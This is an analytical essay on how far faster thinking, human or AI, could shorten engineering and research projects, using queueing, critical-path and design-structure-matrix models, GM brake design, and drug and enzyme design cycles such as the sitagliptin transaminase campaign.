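An engineer who is busy 95 per cent of the time instead of 90 gets about 6 per cent more work done, but each job takes roughly twice as long to finish, including the wait. All of these waits would be shorter if jobs were more similar in length and arrived more evenly, but they would still rise steeply as the engineer got close to being busy all the time. The Initiative saw this effect in a training game that simulated an engineering office with a mixture of easy and hard jobs. McManus reports that queueing alone consistently left jobs in the game idle for more than half the time unless somebody actively managed the flow of work.

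### Does a queue for a busy person count as thinking?

Time in the queue arguably counts as thinking time, because a job waits while people think about other jobs. In the three-person office, a job waits six days at the analyst's desk because the analyst needs two days for each of the three jobs in front. If everybody thought ten times faster and the office took on ten times as many jobs, each wait would shrink to 0.6 days and the whole job from 24 days to 2.4. On this view, the office's elapsed-time share is 100 per cent, assuming that all the work on the jobs is thinking.

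If the office didn't take on more work, the gain could be even larger. In the standard model, making a person s times faster while jobs arrive at the old rate speeds up the average job by a factor of

(s − u) / (1 − u)

For someone who is busy 90 per cent of the time, thinking 10 per cent faster gives a speed-up of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, so jobs pass through in half the time. Amdahl's formula can never give an overall speed-up larger than s, because it holds the waiting fixed or shrinks it in proportion to the work. Here, the faster worker also has more spare hours, so the queue shrinks more than proportionally.

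The case against depends on who gets faster. Suppose only the designer speeds up tenfold. Each job then spends 0.2 days with the designer instead of 8, but still spends 8 days with the analyst and 8 with the checker. The total falls from 24 days to 16.2, a speed-up of about 1.5. If the designer uses the free time to start more jobs, the analyst's pile will grow and each job could take longer than before. The designer can't shorten the analyst's queue by thinking faster, just as thinking faster wouldn't speed up a chemical reaction.

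An office can also shorten queues without anybody thinking faster. McManus describes how the owners of a drawing-release process rearranged it so that drawings moved through one at a time, with almost no waiting, and cut the required signatures by 63 per cent. The average time per drawing fell dramatically, but the savings in engineering hours were small. The share of released drawings that needed rework fell from 66 per cent to under 3. McManus says teams on such projects can typically expect to find ways to cut the time a job takes by 50 to 75 per cent, but engineering effort by only 0 to 25 per cent. A 75 per cent cut makes the job four times faster, whereas infinitely fast thinking would make it only 1.6 times faster if the idle time stayed the same.

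This second argument shows that there are other ways to shorten queues besides faster thought, but not that queues are world-bound. The first argument matters more, because whether a queue counts as thought-bound depends on who speeds up. A forecast in which everyone in an office speeds up should count queues for those people as thought-bound. A forecast about one fast engineer, or one fast AI system passing its work to human reviewers, should leave the reviewers' queues out of the thought-bound total.

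| Part of the 62% idle time that counts as thought-bound | Elapsed-time share | Speed-up with tenfold faster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 1.5 |
| Half | 69% | 2.6 |
| All | 100% | 10 |

These figures come from Amdahl's formula, with all active time counted as thinking and the office taking on enough extra work to stay equally busy. Even if everyone sped up, the last row would probably be too optimistic, because packages also wait for things other than busy people. A supplier may not have sent its data, or the only test rig may be in use. A review board that meets monthly would still meet monthly if its members thought ten times faster, unless they also decided to meet more often. Mapping teams could separate these cases by recording whom or what each package was waiting for on every idle day.

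## A car brake system: mapping which tasks wait for which

Following a single job shows how little of its total time is touch time, but not whether its waiting delays the project. Finding the critical-path share requires a map of the whole project that lists every task and the tasks it waits for. Planners have drawn such maps since the late 1950s. Around 1990, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mapped the design of brake systems at General Motors, where tasks depended on one another in loops that the earlier methods could not handle.

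### Finding the critical path

Two American teams worked out very similar methods at about the same time. Kelley and Walker developed the critical path method for the chemical company du Pont to plan construction and maintenance by computer, and described it in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). The US Navy developed PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, for its Polaris missile. Both methods start from a list of tasks that shows how long each one takes and which others must finish first.

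An invented brake project with four tasks shows how the calculation works:

| Task | Days | Needs | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the layout (thinking) | 6 | nothing | day 0 | day 0 | 0 |
| Draw the parts (thinking) | 12 | layout | day 6 | day 6 | 0 |
| Wear-test the lining | 12 | nothing | day 0 | day 6 | 6 |
| Build and test a prototype | 10 | drawings, wear test | day 18 | day 18 | 0 |

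The forward pass begins at day 0 and calculates the earliest day each task can start. The prototype needs both the wear test, which finishes on day 12, and the drawings, which finish on day 18, so it starts on day 18 and the project ends on day 28. The backward pass begins at day 28 and calculates the latest day each task can start without delaying the project. The wear test takes 12 days and has to finish by day 18, so it can start as late as day 6, which gives it 6 days of slack. The other three tasks have no slack and form the critical path.

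Thinking takes up 18 of the 28 days on that path, a critical-path share of 64 per cent. By Amdahl's formula, very fast thinking could then speed up the project 2.8 times. In fact it can't do better than 1.27 times, because the project takes

max(18/s, 12) + 10 days

where s is the speed of thought.

| Speed of thought | Layout and drawings (days) | Wear test (days) | Whole project (days) | Actual speed-up | Amdahl's formula with 64% |
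|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 15 | 12 | 25 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 12 | 22 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 1.27 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 12 | 22 | 1.27 | 2.37 |

When thinking is 1.5 times faster, the drawings and the wear test both finish on day 12. If thinking is any faster than that, the critical path runs through the wear test and includes no thinking. The critical-path share therefore predicts the effect of small speed-ups well but can greatly overstate the effect of large ones. A forecast for thinking ten times faster must also account for the tasks that have slack today.

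When Kelley and Walker presented their method, a listener from Boeing asked whether shortening a schedule might replace one critical path with another. Walker answered that compressing a schedule adds critical paths, and that the old one doesn't drop out entirely. That makes sense for a manager who pays to shorten tasks, since the manager has no reason to pay to make one chain shorter than the next longest. But faster thinking speeds up every thinking task, whether or not that shortens the schedule, so the old path can drop out.

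In du Pont's first full test, the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10 per cent of the jobs were critical. The team included 156 design and delivery constraints and found just seven critical deliveries, three of which the company's ordinary schedulers had missed. It calculated that the project could finish two months early at no extra cost, and a further two months early for 1 per cent more in direct costs. The method also helped with maintenance. At du Pont's works in Louisville, the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly because of better planning.

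The basic method assumes there are enough people to do each task when its turn comes. In one case Kelley and Walker describe, the schedule called for 27 mechanics when 8 were available, and allowing for the shortage lengthened the critical path by about 20 per cent. The queues in engineering design offices come from the same kind of shortage, so a critical path based only on the order of tasks leaves out those queues.

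### When nobody knows how long a task will take

The Navy wanted to schedule research as well as construction. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task* (1958) admits that this meant scheduling "intellectual activity", with little past experience to go on. Its answer was to ask engineers for three estimates of each task's duration: an optimistic one a, a most likely one m and a pessimistic one b. The expected duration was then

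(a + 4m + b) / 6

and the variance, a measure of the uncertainty, was ((b − a)/6)². A task that would most likely take 6 weeks, but might take 4 or 14, had an expected duration of 7. Adding up the variances along a path gave the chance of meeting a deadline. In the Office's worked example, the final event was scheduled for week 82 but expected in week 92, and had a 5 per cent chance of being on time.

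Kelley and Walker objected that calculating with expected durations makes every date too early. Suppose a prototype needs two parts, each equally likely to take 4 or 8 weeks. Each part's expected duration is 6 weeks, so PERT would schedule the prototype to start in week 6. But both parts are ready by week 4 only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the prototype has to wait until week 8, so on average it starts in week 7.

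Uncertainty also means nobody can be sure in advance which path will be critical. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) revises the estimated durations as a project runs, and finds several nearly critical paths where the ordinary method gives only one. Some activities off the original critical path had a high probability of becoming critical. If one of these paths is mostly drawing and another is mostly testing, the critical-path share depends on which one runs late.

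### Loops and the design structure matrix

Both methods need an order in which people can do the tasks, and design work often has none. For example, the width of a brake rotor affects how hot the brakes get, and that heat affects how wide the rotor should be. The forward pass cannot find an earliest start for either decision because each depends on the other.

Donald Steward's 1981 design structure matrix can show such loops. It is a square table in which every task has a row and a column. Marks along a task's row show which other tasks it needs information from. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) explains how to reorder the tasks so that as many marks as possible fall below the diagonal. A mark below the diagonal means that the information comes from an earlier task. If all the marks fall there, the critical path method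 works. If some stay above the diagonal whatever the order, the tasks they connect are part of a loop, or "coupled block".

Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, give the example of a camera. The designers first set the specifications and then choose a concept. After that, they can design the lens optics and then the lens housing without going back. But the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism all depend on one another. The project takes

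a + b + max(L, g + h)

where a and b are the times for the specifications and the concept, g and h are the times for the optics and the housing, and L is the time that the four coupled tasks take together. The critical path method can supply everything except L. A planner could treat the four as one big task and guess its length, but Eppinger and colleagues object that this hides the real design problem.

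Taking a task out of the loop can greatly shorten the time to a first prototype. Eppinger and colleagues compared two firms that designed nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors. One designed the casing, wiring and optics together, and needed five to ten rounds of negotiation, taking up to six months, before it could make tools for a first prototype. The other left the wiring out of the loop and built its first prototype with crude wiring after two rounds and a few weeks. It still had to finish the wiring later, so the whole project wasn't necessarily many times faster. But the time it saved on the first prototype came from the order of the work, and Eppinger and colleagues thought its final product was better quality.

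### How much rework a loop creates

To estimate how much work a loop involves, Smith and Eppinger turned the marks into numbers. In their work transformation matrix A, each number is the fraction of one task that people have to redo after a full round of work on another. The list u(t) gives the amount of work on every task in pass t, measured against that task's first pass, so u(0) is a list of ones. Each pass creates the work for the next:

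u(t+1) = A u(t)

Adding up all the passes gives u(0) + A u(0) + A² u(0) + …, which comes to

total work = (I − A)⁻¹ u(0)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Take just two tasks, designing a rotor and testing how hot it gets. Suppose a full round of testing makes the engineers redo half of the design, and a full redesign makes them repeat 40 per cent of the testing.

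| Pass | Rotor design | Heat testing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| All passes | 1.875 | 1.75 |

The totals come from solving two equations, x = 1 + 0.5y for the design and y = 1 + 0.4x for the testing. If the engineers, without thinking any faster, came to understand heat well enough that a round of testing overturned only 10 per cent of the design, the totals would fall to 1.146 and 1.458. If the first pass takes equally long for both tasks, the work would fall from 3.625 units to 2.604, a factor of 1.39.

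The saving in calendar time can be quite different. In Smith and Eppinger's model, people work on all the coupled tasks in parallel in every pass. If the first pass takes 5 days of design and 10 days of testing, testing is also the longer task in every later pass, so the project takes 17.5 days however fast the engineers think. Cutting the 50 per cent to 10 per cent would shorten the project to 14.6 days, a speed-up of 1.2, because the engineers would repeat less of the testing.

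Larger matrices are harder to read, so Smith and Eppinger used their eigenvalues, which measure how quickly the rework dies away. With two tasks, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of the product of the two rework fractions, √(0.5 × 0.4), or 0.45. On average, each pass involves 0.45 times as much work as the one before. A group of tasks with an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 goes through the equivalent of 1/(1 − λ) complete passes, which is 1.8 here. If λ is 1 or more, the rework never dies away. Each eigenvalue has an eigenvector, which gives the weight of each task in the group, which Smith and Eppinger call a "design mode".

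Smith and Eppinger also assume that the rework in each pass is proportional to the work in the previous pass, and that the fractions stay the same throughout the project. They concede that both assumptions are hard to defend from evidence, but argue that most of the rework comes in the first few passes, so later changes in the fractions would not matter much. This defence is reasonable for loops that settle quickly but weaker for slow loops, which delay projects most.

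*Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (2011), which uses the same kind of matrix, cites a 2003 analysis of the Boeing 767 in which half of the engineering labour budget went on redoing unsatisfactory work. If that figure is right, the total work was about twice the first pass, slightly more than in the two-task example.

### What the brake study found

The brake map comes from *A method for systems design using precedence relationships* (Black, Fine and Sachs, 1990). The researchers asked the design engineers, but not the managers, which parameters they had to know before setting each of the others. The map covered more than 100 design parameters, such as rotor diameter and lining material. According to Eppinger and colleagues, the engineers found it enlightening and many asked for a copy, because nobody had drawn the whole process before.

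About a third of the parameters followed fairly directly from the customer's requirements, and engineers could set another group at the end with little backtracking. A block of 28 interdependent parameters came between these two groups. This block included building and testing prototypes, because the engineers needed test results before they could set some of the parameters.

Smith and Eppinger then spent several months at General Motors' brake design facility. They asked the engineers why they needed each piece of information and how important it was, then sorted the answers into strong, medium and weak dependence, with values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. A strong dependence meant redoing half of a task. They collected no data on how long anything took.

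Two design modes accounted for the parameters with the most rework. The first was a group of eight that together determine whether the car stops in a short enough distance without skidding. The second concerned heat, and included the splash shield, the airflow under the car and the width of the rotor. The model's totals for some of the parameters were:

| Parameter | Total work (first pass = 1) | Design mode |
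|---|---|---|
| Vehicle deceleration rate | 7.2 | Stopping distance |
| Required pedal force | 5.9 | Stopping distance |
| Front lining material | 4.6 | Stopping distance |
| Brake torque against skid point | 3.8 | Stopping distance |
| Rotor width | 3.4 | Heat |
| Rotor cooling coefficient | 3.4 | Heat |
| Front splash shield shape | 3.2 | Heat |
| Drum envelope and attachment points | 1.1 | Neither |

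The average over all 28 parameters is 2.7. If every first pass took equally long, 63 per cent of the work in the block would be rework.

Before the study, the engineers thought that noise, pulsation and wear controlled how many rounds of redesign they went through. All three are related to heat, which came second in the model. Stopping distance came first, but the engineers had a computer simulation that predicted it well, so repeating those calculations no longer added much time to the project. They had few such tools for heat, so each new design needed slow tests in a laboratory or on the road.

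The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to how long a loop takes. Suppose a round of stopping-distance work took one day on a computer and a round of heat work took 20 days of testing. Seven rounds of the first would take a week, and three rounds of the second would take 60 days. The engineers' view of what was slowing them down may have matched calendar time better than the model's ranking did.

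Smith and Eppinger say that the two modes account for most of the time taken by the redesign loops. But their figures don't include durations, so they can only support a claim about the amount of repetition. They also don't report comparing the model's totals with how often the engineers had revised each parameter. The evidence for the model is that the two groups it identified make physical sense, and that the engineers already knew one of them was troublesome.

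As a result of the study, General Motors' brake group started a large research effort to build better models of heat in brakes. A good enough model would replace a slow loop of physical testing with a fast one on a computer, as had already happened for stopping distance. But the engineers did not know the specific causes of noise, pulsation and wear, and did not expect anyone to fully solve these problems soon. Finding the causes would probably take a lot of testing first.

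### From a task map to a thought-bound share

A work transformation matrix could be used to calculate a thought-bound share that allows for rework. If task i takes wᵢ days on its first pass, its total work is Uᵢ times the first pass, and a fraction hᵢ of it is thinking, then thinking's share of all the task time is

Σ hᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ / Σ wᵢ Uᵢ

The brake study gives only the Uᵢ, and the share of time spent thinking depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose that setting the six parameters in the heat mode involved only testing and setting the other 22 involved only thinking. If every first pass took equally long, thinking would make up 77 per cent of the task time. If each test took ten times as long as each thinking task, it would make up 25 per cent. With the tasks done one after another, Amdahl's ceiling would be 4.3 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

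The Uᵢ are also uncertain because they depend on the values that Smith and Eppinger chose for strong, medium and weak. Smith and Eppinger note that multiplying all the values by a constant leaves the design modes the same, which makes the method fairly reliable for finding out which tasks belong together, but not for calculating the totals. If the largest eigenvalue were 0.8, the slowest mode would go through the equivalent of 5 complete passes. Raising every value by 10 per cent would raise the eigenvalue to 0.88 and the number of passes to 8.3. An engineer would struggle to judge a difference that small, such as whether a change upstream usually means redoing 50 or 55 per cent of a task.

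Brake design was also a favourable case, because the field was mature and the engineers had enough experience to say which tasks depended on which. Smith and Eppinger leave open whether anyone could produce a reliable matrix for a less familiar problem. In research, people often don't know which experiments they will need until they see the results of earlier ones, so a matrix drawn up at the start would probably miss many of the loops.

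### Maps from project records

Project records can be used to check some of these estimates. *Local network growth* (2026) analyses a collection of real project schedules and finds that larger projects have a smaller share of their activities on the critical path. A delay reaches the next task only if it is longer than the spare time between the two. The fraction of activities that ended up late depended on how easily delays spread through the whole network, and it had almost no correlation with a measure based on the size of the critical path.

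Delays spread more easily than time savings, because one late input is enough to hold up a task, but the task can start early only if all its inputs arrive early. In a large project where thinking and testing feed into the same tasks, speeding up only the thinking may therefore save much less time than slowing it down by the same number of days would add.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to fill in missing dependencies. *CONSTRUCTA* (2025) uses them to find activities in fabrication plant construction schedules that should follow one another but have no listed link. *Context operations to architecture modelling output from large language models* (2026) cites Koh (2025) on using language models to generate design structure matrices. Engineers still use these matrices to find feedback loops, as *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation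 codes* (2026) describes for designs that combine several technical disciplines.

A language model can only guess at a dependency, much as an engineer does in an interview. To estimate how much of the work is limited by thinking, it would be more useful to log every time an engineer reopened a finished task, what had changed, and how long the revision took. That would replace the estimated rework fractions and durations with measured ones. The log would also need to record how much of each revision the engineer spent thinking and how much waiting for a test.

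## Drug and enzyme design: how long each experiment takes and how many must follow one another

The brake engineers kept returning to slow heat tests because each result changed the next design. People who design drugs and enzymes also work in loops, but theirs are more regular, since each round goes through the same steps in the same order. If every round takes about as long as the last, a project takes

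total time = r × (t/s + w)

where r is the number of rounds that must follow one another (the serial depth), t is the thinking time in a round, s is the speed of thought and w is the world-bound time in a round. Beal (2015), in *Bridging the Gap*, uses the same product of cycles and cycle time to look for bottlenecks in synthetic biology, which redesigns living organisms by changing their DNA.

Faster thinking reduces only the thinking time, t/s, while better thinking can also reduce the number of rounds, r. The length of a round is fairly easy to measure. The number of rounds needed is harder to measure, because a finished project shows only how many it took.

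### The design–make–test–analyse cycle

Medicinal chemists improve a potential drug by repeating four steps. They design molecules that should act on a chosen biological target, make them, test how well they work, and analyse the results to decide what to design next. Design and analysis are mostly thinking, while making and testing are mostly limited by physical processes.

*Query Matters* (2026) gives typical durations for the two physical steps, making a compound and testing it. A new compound takes at least three chemical reactions to make, and about six on average. At one day per reaction, an average compound takes six days to make, but considerably longer if the chemists first have to work out a route or find the right conditions. Tests inside a large drug company usually give results within a week, while outside laboratories can take much longer. Making and testing an average compound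 therefore takes around 13 days when things go well.

The share taken by design and analysis then depends on how long the chemists spend on them:

| Design and analysis per round | Length of round | Elapsed-time share | Ceiling on speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 days | 7% | 1.08 |
| 2 days | 15 days | 13% | 1.15 |
| 5 days | 18 days | 28% | 1.38 |

These thinking times are assumed, not measured. The table also treats all the making as world-bound, although some of it is thinking, such as choosing a route or deciding what to try after a reaction fails. A faster thinker would spend less time on those choices but would still have to run the reactions to find out whether the route works.

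Chemistry doesn't fix the length of a round either. *Making medicinal chemistry more effective* (Andersson and colleagues, 2009) describes how AstraZeneca applied Lean Sigma, which is related to the lean methods that aerospace companies used to map their engineering offices. Synthesising, analysing and purifying compounds came to take much less time. The changes concerned how teams worked together, so a good part of the saving probably came from compounds waiting less between steps.

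Testing has similar queues. One drug-discovery group mapped how its compounds got from storage to a test and found only 11 minutes of value-adding work in a procedure that took days. After minor changes, the group could turn solid compounds into test-ready plates in under four hours and deliver results the same working day. In the example above, cutting the test from seven days to one would shorten the round from 15 days to 9. The chemists would still need two days to think, so the thought-bound share would rise from 13 to 22 per cent.

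The laboratory procedure in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (Yang, Lal and colleagues, 2025) adds up to at least 12 days per round of experiments. A supplier took one week to deliver the genes for new versions of an enzyme. The team put the genes into bacteria and grew them overnight, let the cultures stand for most of the next day, and grew them for a second night. They spent a third night growing fresh cultures from frozen stock, a fourth getting the bacteria to produce the enzyme, and a fifth running the reaction they wanted to test. If choosing the next set of genes took one day, thinking would make up about 8 per cent of the round.

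Beal's estimates for synthetic biology are similar, with minutes to hours for design and days to weeks for building and testing. Beal thinks design matters more than its small share of a single cycle suggests, because poor designs cause extra cycles, and he attributes the whole of an unproductive cycle to design. Suppose a project took eleven rounds and a perfect designer would have needed one. Imperfect design would then account for 91 per cent of the project's time, which better thinking could have saved. If the designers spent only 8 per cent of the project's time thinking, doing the same thinking faster could have saved at most that 8 per cent.

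### Eleven rounds for sitagliptin

Sitagliptin is the active ingredient of Januvia, Merck's diabetes drug. In the original factory process, a late step used a rhodium catalyst and high-pressure hydrogen to turn a ketone into an amine. Merck and the enzyme company Codexis wanted an enzyme to do this instead. In *Biocatalytic asymmetric synthesis of chiral amines from ketones applied to sitagliptin manufacture*, Savile, Janey and colleagues (2010) describe starting with a transaminase, a type of enzyme that moves an amine group from one molecule to another. It had the right catalytic machinery but no activity on Merck's ketone, which was too big for the pocket where the reaction happens.

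The team used directed evolution. In each round, engineers make many mutated versions of an enzyme, test them and build the next round on the best ones. This only works if at least one version has some activity, since otherwise there is no best one to pick. James Mitchell Crow, in *Chemistry World*, quotes Janey as saying that getting from nothing to something was the hard part. The team solved this with "substrate walking". It first evolved the enzyme on a cut-down version of the ketone that the enzyme could already handle slightly. Once one side of the pocket had opened up, the team switched to the full molecule and worked on the other side.

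In Janey (2011), *A Biocatalytic Manufacturing Route for Januvia®*, a set of conference slides, the early activity on the full ketone is 0.7 per cent conversion in 24 hours, in a very dilute solution. A factory needs nearly complete conversion in a concentrated one. The team closed the gap by making the test harder as the enzyme improved:

| Round | Ketone (g per litre) | Solvent added to the water | Temperature | pH |
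|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 5% DMSO | 22 °C | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5% methanol | 30 °C | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5% methanol | 30 °C | 8.5 |
| 5 | 40 | 10% methanol | 45 °C | 8.5 |
| 6 | 100 | 20% DMSO | 45 °C | 8.5 |
| 7 to 9 | 100 | 30–40% DMSO | 45 °C | 8.5 |
| 10 and 11 | 200–275 | 50% DMSO | 45 °C | 10 |

The round 1 enzymes would probably have shown no measurable activity under round 11 conditions, so the team couldn't have used the final test to choose between them. Testing more plates in round 1 would not have solved that problem. The final enzyme had 27 mutations by Crow's count and 25 by Janey's, and finding them all at once by chance is practically impossible.

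Some of the later rounds also depended on facts that nobody had at the start. Merck's chemists began developing the factory process with the best enzyme from round 5, while Codexis carried on evolving it. At 40 grams per litre in 10 per cent methanol, the ketone separated out as an oil. The chemists switched to 50 per cent DMSO, and later rounds selected for enzymes that could tolerate it. Someone who could have predicted the perfect enzyme for the original conditions would therefore have designed it for the wrong solvent, unless they had also foreseen the oil. (Running the two efforts side by side must have saved calendar time as well, since process development did not have to wait for round 11.)

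It is hard to judge how many of the eleven rounds better thinking could have saved. The team was already choosing mutations carefully. In one screen, it tested 576 mutations taken from seven related enzymes instead of random ones, and found 26 that improved activity by a factor of 1.25 to 5. Janey puts the hit rate at ten times that of random mutation. The team also used a statistical method to sort mutations into helpful, neutral and harmful before combining them.

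### Three rounds with machine learning

Yang and colleagues needed only three rounds to improve a different enzyme, a heat-stable protein from a microbe, for a reaction it does not carry out in nature. The reaction makes two products that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, and the starting enzyme yielded 12 per cent of the one they wanted. They chose to change five positions in the active site. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there were 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible versions.

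They first tried changing one position at a time, but no single change helped much. Combining the best single changes didn't work either, because the effect of a change at one position depended on what was at the others. This dependence, called epistasis, is a serious problem for directed evolution, which usually adds one mutation per round and can get stuck when no single mutation looks helpful.

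The machine-learning campaign began with 216 random versions, most of them changed at several positions. Yang and colleagues measured their yields and trained five small neural networks to predict yield from sequence. They treated a prediction as uncertain when the five networks gave different answers. An algorithm then picked 90 new versions, favouring those with a high predicted yield but also including some uncertain ones that might turn out well. Nearly a third of the 90 met the goal better than the best of the original 216. The team retrained the networks on these results and the algorithm picked another 90, the best of which gave the wanted product in 93 per cent yield. Most of the improvement had already come with the first 90, where the best enzyme gave about 86 per cent.

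Yang and colleagues estimate that ordinary directed evolution would have needed around five rounds. If the rounds were equally long, it would have taken about 1.7 times as long as the three-round machine-learning campaign. But they didn't run the ordinary campaign, and their single-mutation tests suggest it might have stalled. The count of three rounds also leaves out the earlier screens that picked the starting enzyme and tested single changes.

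In simulations on two proteins for which other researchers had already measured nearly all 160,000 combinations at four positions, the machine-learning method generally reached better enzymes than the average ordinary campaign. However, it used one random batch followed by four more rounds of 96 tests, while the ordinary method fixed the four positions in four steps of about 20 tests each. The simulations are therefore good evidence that machine learning finds better enzymes, but not that it needs fewer rounds.

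The gap between three rounds and eleven is even weaker evidence about machine learning, because the problems were so different, as two other projects help to show. *Looking Back* (2020), a history of enzyme engineering, describes how the drug company GSK took three rounds to evolve an enzyme for making an experimental drug. Treadell, Surman and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and evolution of an (R)-selective transaminase for production of sitagliptin*, went back to Merck's ketone with a different starting enzyme.

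| Project | Rounds | Starting point | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savile and colleagues | 11 | No activity on the ketone | Works in the factory process, at up to 275 g per litre |
| *Looking Back* (GSK) | 3 | Suitable enzyme from a panel of at least 85 | 13 mutations, aimed at process requirements |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 | 12% yield of the wanted product | 93% yield in small laboratory reactions |
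| Treadell and colleagues | One reasoned mutation, 2 rounds, then shuffling | No forward activity, but 8% conversion in reverse | 24% conversion at about 2 g per litre |

Yang and colleagues started with an enzyme that already worked moderately well, and they didn't have to make it survive half-strength solvent at 45 °C. GSK had an industrial goal, but it also started with a suitable enzyme. Its first round tested changes at 256 of the enzyme's 296 positions, up to 4,864 single changes in all. Statistical analysis then guided how the team combined these changes in the next two rounds, and the very wide first round reduced the number of later rounds needed.

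The work by Treadell and colleagues is the closest comparison with the original campaign because it had the same target molecule. Before any engineering, their enzyme converted over 80 per cent of the cut-down ketone, compared with 3 per cent for Merck and Codexis's starting enzyme under similar conditions. They avoided substrate walking by running the reaction backwards, from sitagliptin to the ketone, where they could measure some activity. They then compared their enzyme's predicted structure with the known structure of the earlier one, which suggested that a bulky amino acid was blocking the entrance to the pocket. Replacing it, a single step based on reasoning, raised the reverse conversion from 8 to 64 per cent.

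Each of the two rounds of mutation and the final shuffling of genes needed the previous result, so the project had about four steps in series. The final enzyme converted 24 per cent of the ketone at roughly the concentration that Merck and Codexis used in their first two rounds. Treadell and colleagues describe it as a starting point for an industrial catalyst. They would still have to do most of the work that Merck and Codexis did from round 3 to round 11 to make their enzyme robust enough for industrial use, so the two projects may need a similar number of steps in series to reach a factory.

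Drug companies also report large savings from AI design, but mostly in the number of compounds made. The review *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) covers INS018_055, a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI. The company says its chemists made fewer than 80 compounds over 30 months. The review calls this a 92 to 98 per cent reduction from traditional campaigns, which implies that those make about 1,000 to 4,000 compounds. The review adds that such improvements are specific to the case, and nobody ran a traditional campaign on the same target for comparison.

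Even if the figures are exactly right, they are not enough to determine the serial depth. Eighty compounds could mean eight rounds of ten or forty rounds of two. At 15 days a round, about 60 rounds fit into 30 months, so either schedule would have been possible.

### Searching with several tests at once

A simple search problem shows why even an ideal experimenter may need several rounds. Suppose an engineer has N temperature settings, in increasing order, and wants to find the highest one at which an enzyme still works. Each test shows whether the enzyme works at one setting. Testing the middle setting rules out half the possibilities, and the engineer can then test the middle of the remaining range.

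With p tests at once, the engineer can space them evenly and split the range into p + 1 parts. The results show which part contains the answer, so each round divides the number of possibilities by p + 1. The search takes the smallest number of rounds r for which

(p + 1)^r ≥ N

For a million settings, with 13 days to make and test things in each round, this gives:

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | World-bound time |
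|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 260 days |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 78 days |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 39 days |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 26 days |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 13 days |

The first few extra tests per round save the most time. Going from 1 test per round to 9 removes 14 rounds, while going from 99 to 999 removes one. Halving the number of rounds requires roughly squaring the number of tests per round, and going from two rounds to one takes about 500 times as many tests in total. Räcke's lecture notes *Lower Bounds* give a theorem that searching a sorted list of N items with p comparisons per step always takes on the order of log N / log(p + 1) steps, so spacing the tests more cleverly can't reduce the number of rounds by much.

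The saving also depends on sharing the results immediately. Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, studied the same problem on a computer with p processors. If the processors can all read the same piece of memory at once, the number of steps grows with log N / log p. If they can't, it grows with log N − log p, because they spend steps passing information around. For a million items and 100 processors, the first expression is about 3 and the second about 13, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors. Laboratories that run tests side by side but share the results slowly could similarly lose much of the benefit.

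Beal puts the search in terms of information. Each halving of the possibilities is one bit, so finding one option among a million takes about 20 bits. The expected number of rounds is

bits needed / bits gained per round

In an ordered search, a round of 9 tests gains 3.3 bits and a round of 99 gains 6.6. Designs in biology usually have no such order, so testing one design may give no information about the others. Beal gives the example of engineering a set of five enzymes in a cell. For each enzyme, the designer chooses one of ten promoters and one of ten other control sequences, which together set how much of the enzyme the cell makes. The genes can also go in any order and face either way. That makes 3.8 × 10¹³ possible designs, or 45 bits.

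On this problem, a little understanding gains far more than an enormous number of tests. Testing ten billion of the designs, picked arbitrarily, would gain 0.0004 bits. Finding out which promoter one enzyme should have would gain 3.3 bits, and using insulators, pieces of DNA that stop the order and direction of the genes from mattering, would gain 11.9 bits.

With three enzymes instead of five, there are only 48 million designs, and a laboratory that could screen them all would need just one round and no understanding of the problem. Beal cites an estimate that screening is practical up to somewhere between a million and a billion designs per round, or about 20 to 30 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of designs, so brute force becomes nearly useless only slightly beyond that range.

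Yang and colleagues' problem, at 21.6 bits, is near the bottom of that range. They tested only 396 of 3.2 million versions, about 0.01 per cent, so the networks must have learned something about untested versions from the results. An unordered search comes closer to the ordered one when each result reveals more about similar versions.

### Problems that parallel tests cannot shorten

Some problems stay long however many tests run at once. Computer scientists study them by counting the rounds of questions an algorithm needs when it can ask a huge number of questions in each round. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved a limit of this kind for finding the lowest point of a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl and has no false bottoms. (They note that Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994, which they did not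 know about when they wrote theirs.)

The algorithm can choose points and learn the height of the bowl at each one. In every round it can ask about a number of points up to any fixed power of n, where n is the number of variables. For any such algorithm with r rounds, there is a convex function on which its final answer is too high by at least

GD × (1 / (2√(r + 1)) − (r + ½) log n / √n)

with high probability. G is the steepest slope allowed and D is the width of the search region. When r is well below n^(1/3) / log n, the second term hardly matters and the error falls in proportion to 1/√r. Ordinary algorithms that ask one question per round already manage that rate. To halve the error, any algorithm therefore needs about four times as many rounds, and asking more questions in each round does not help.

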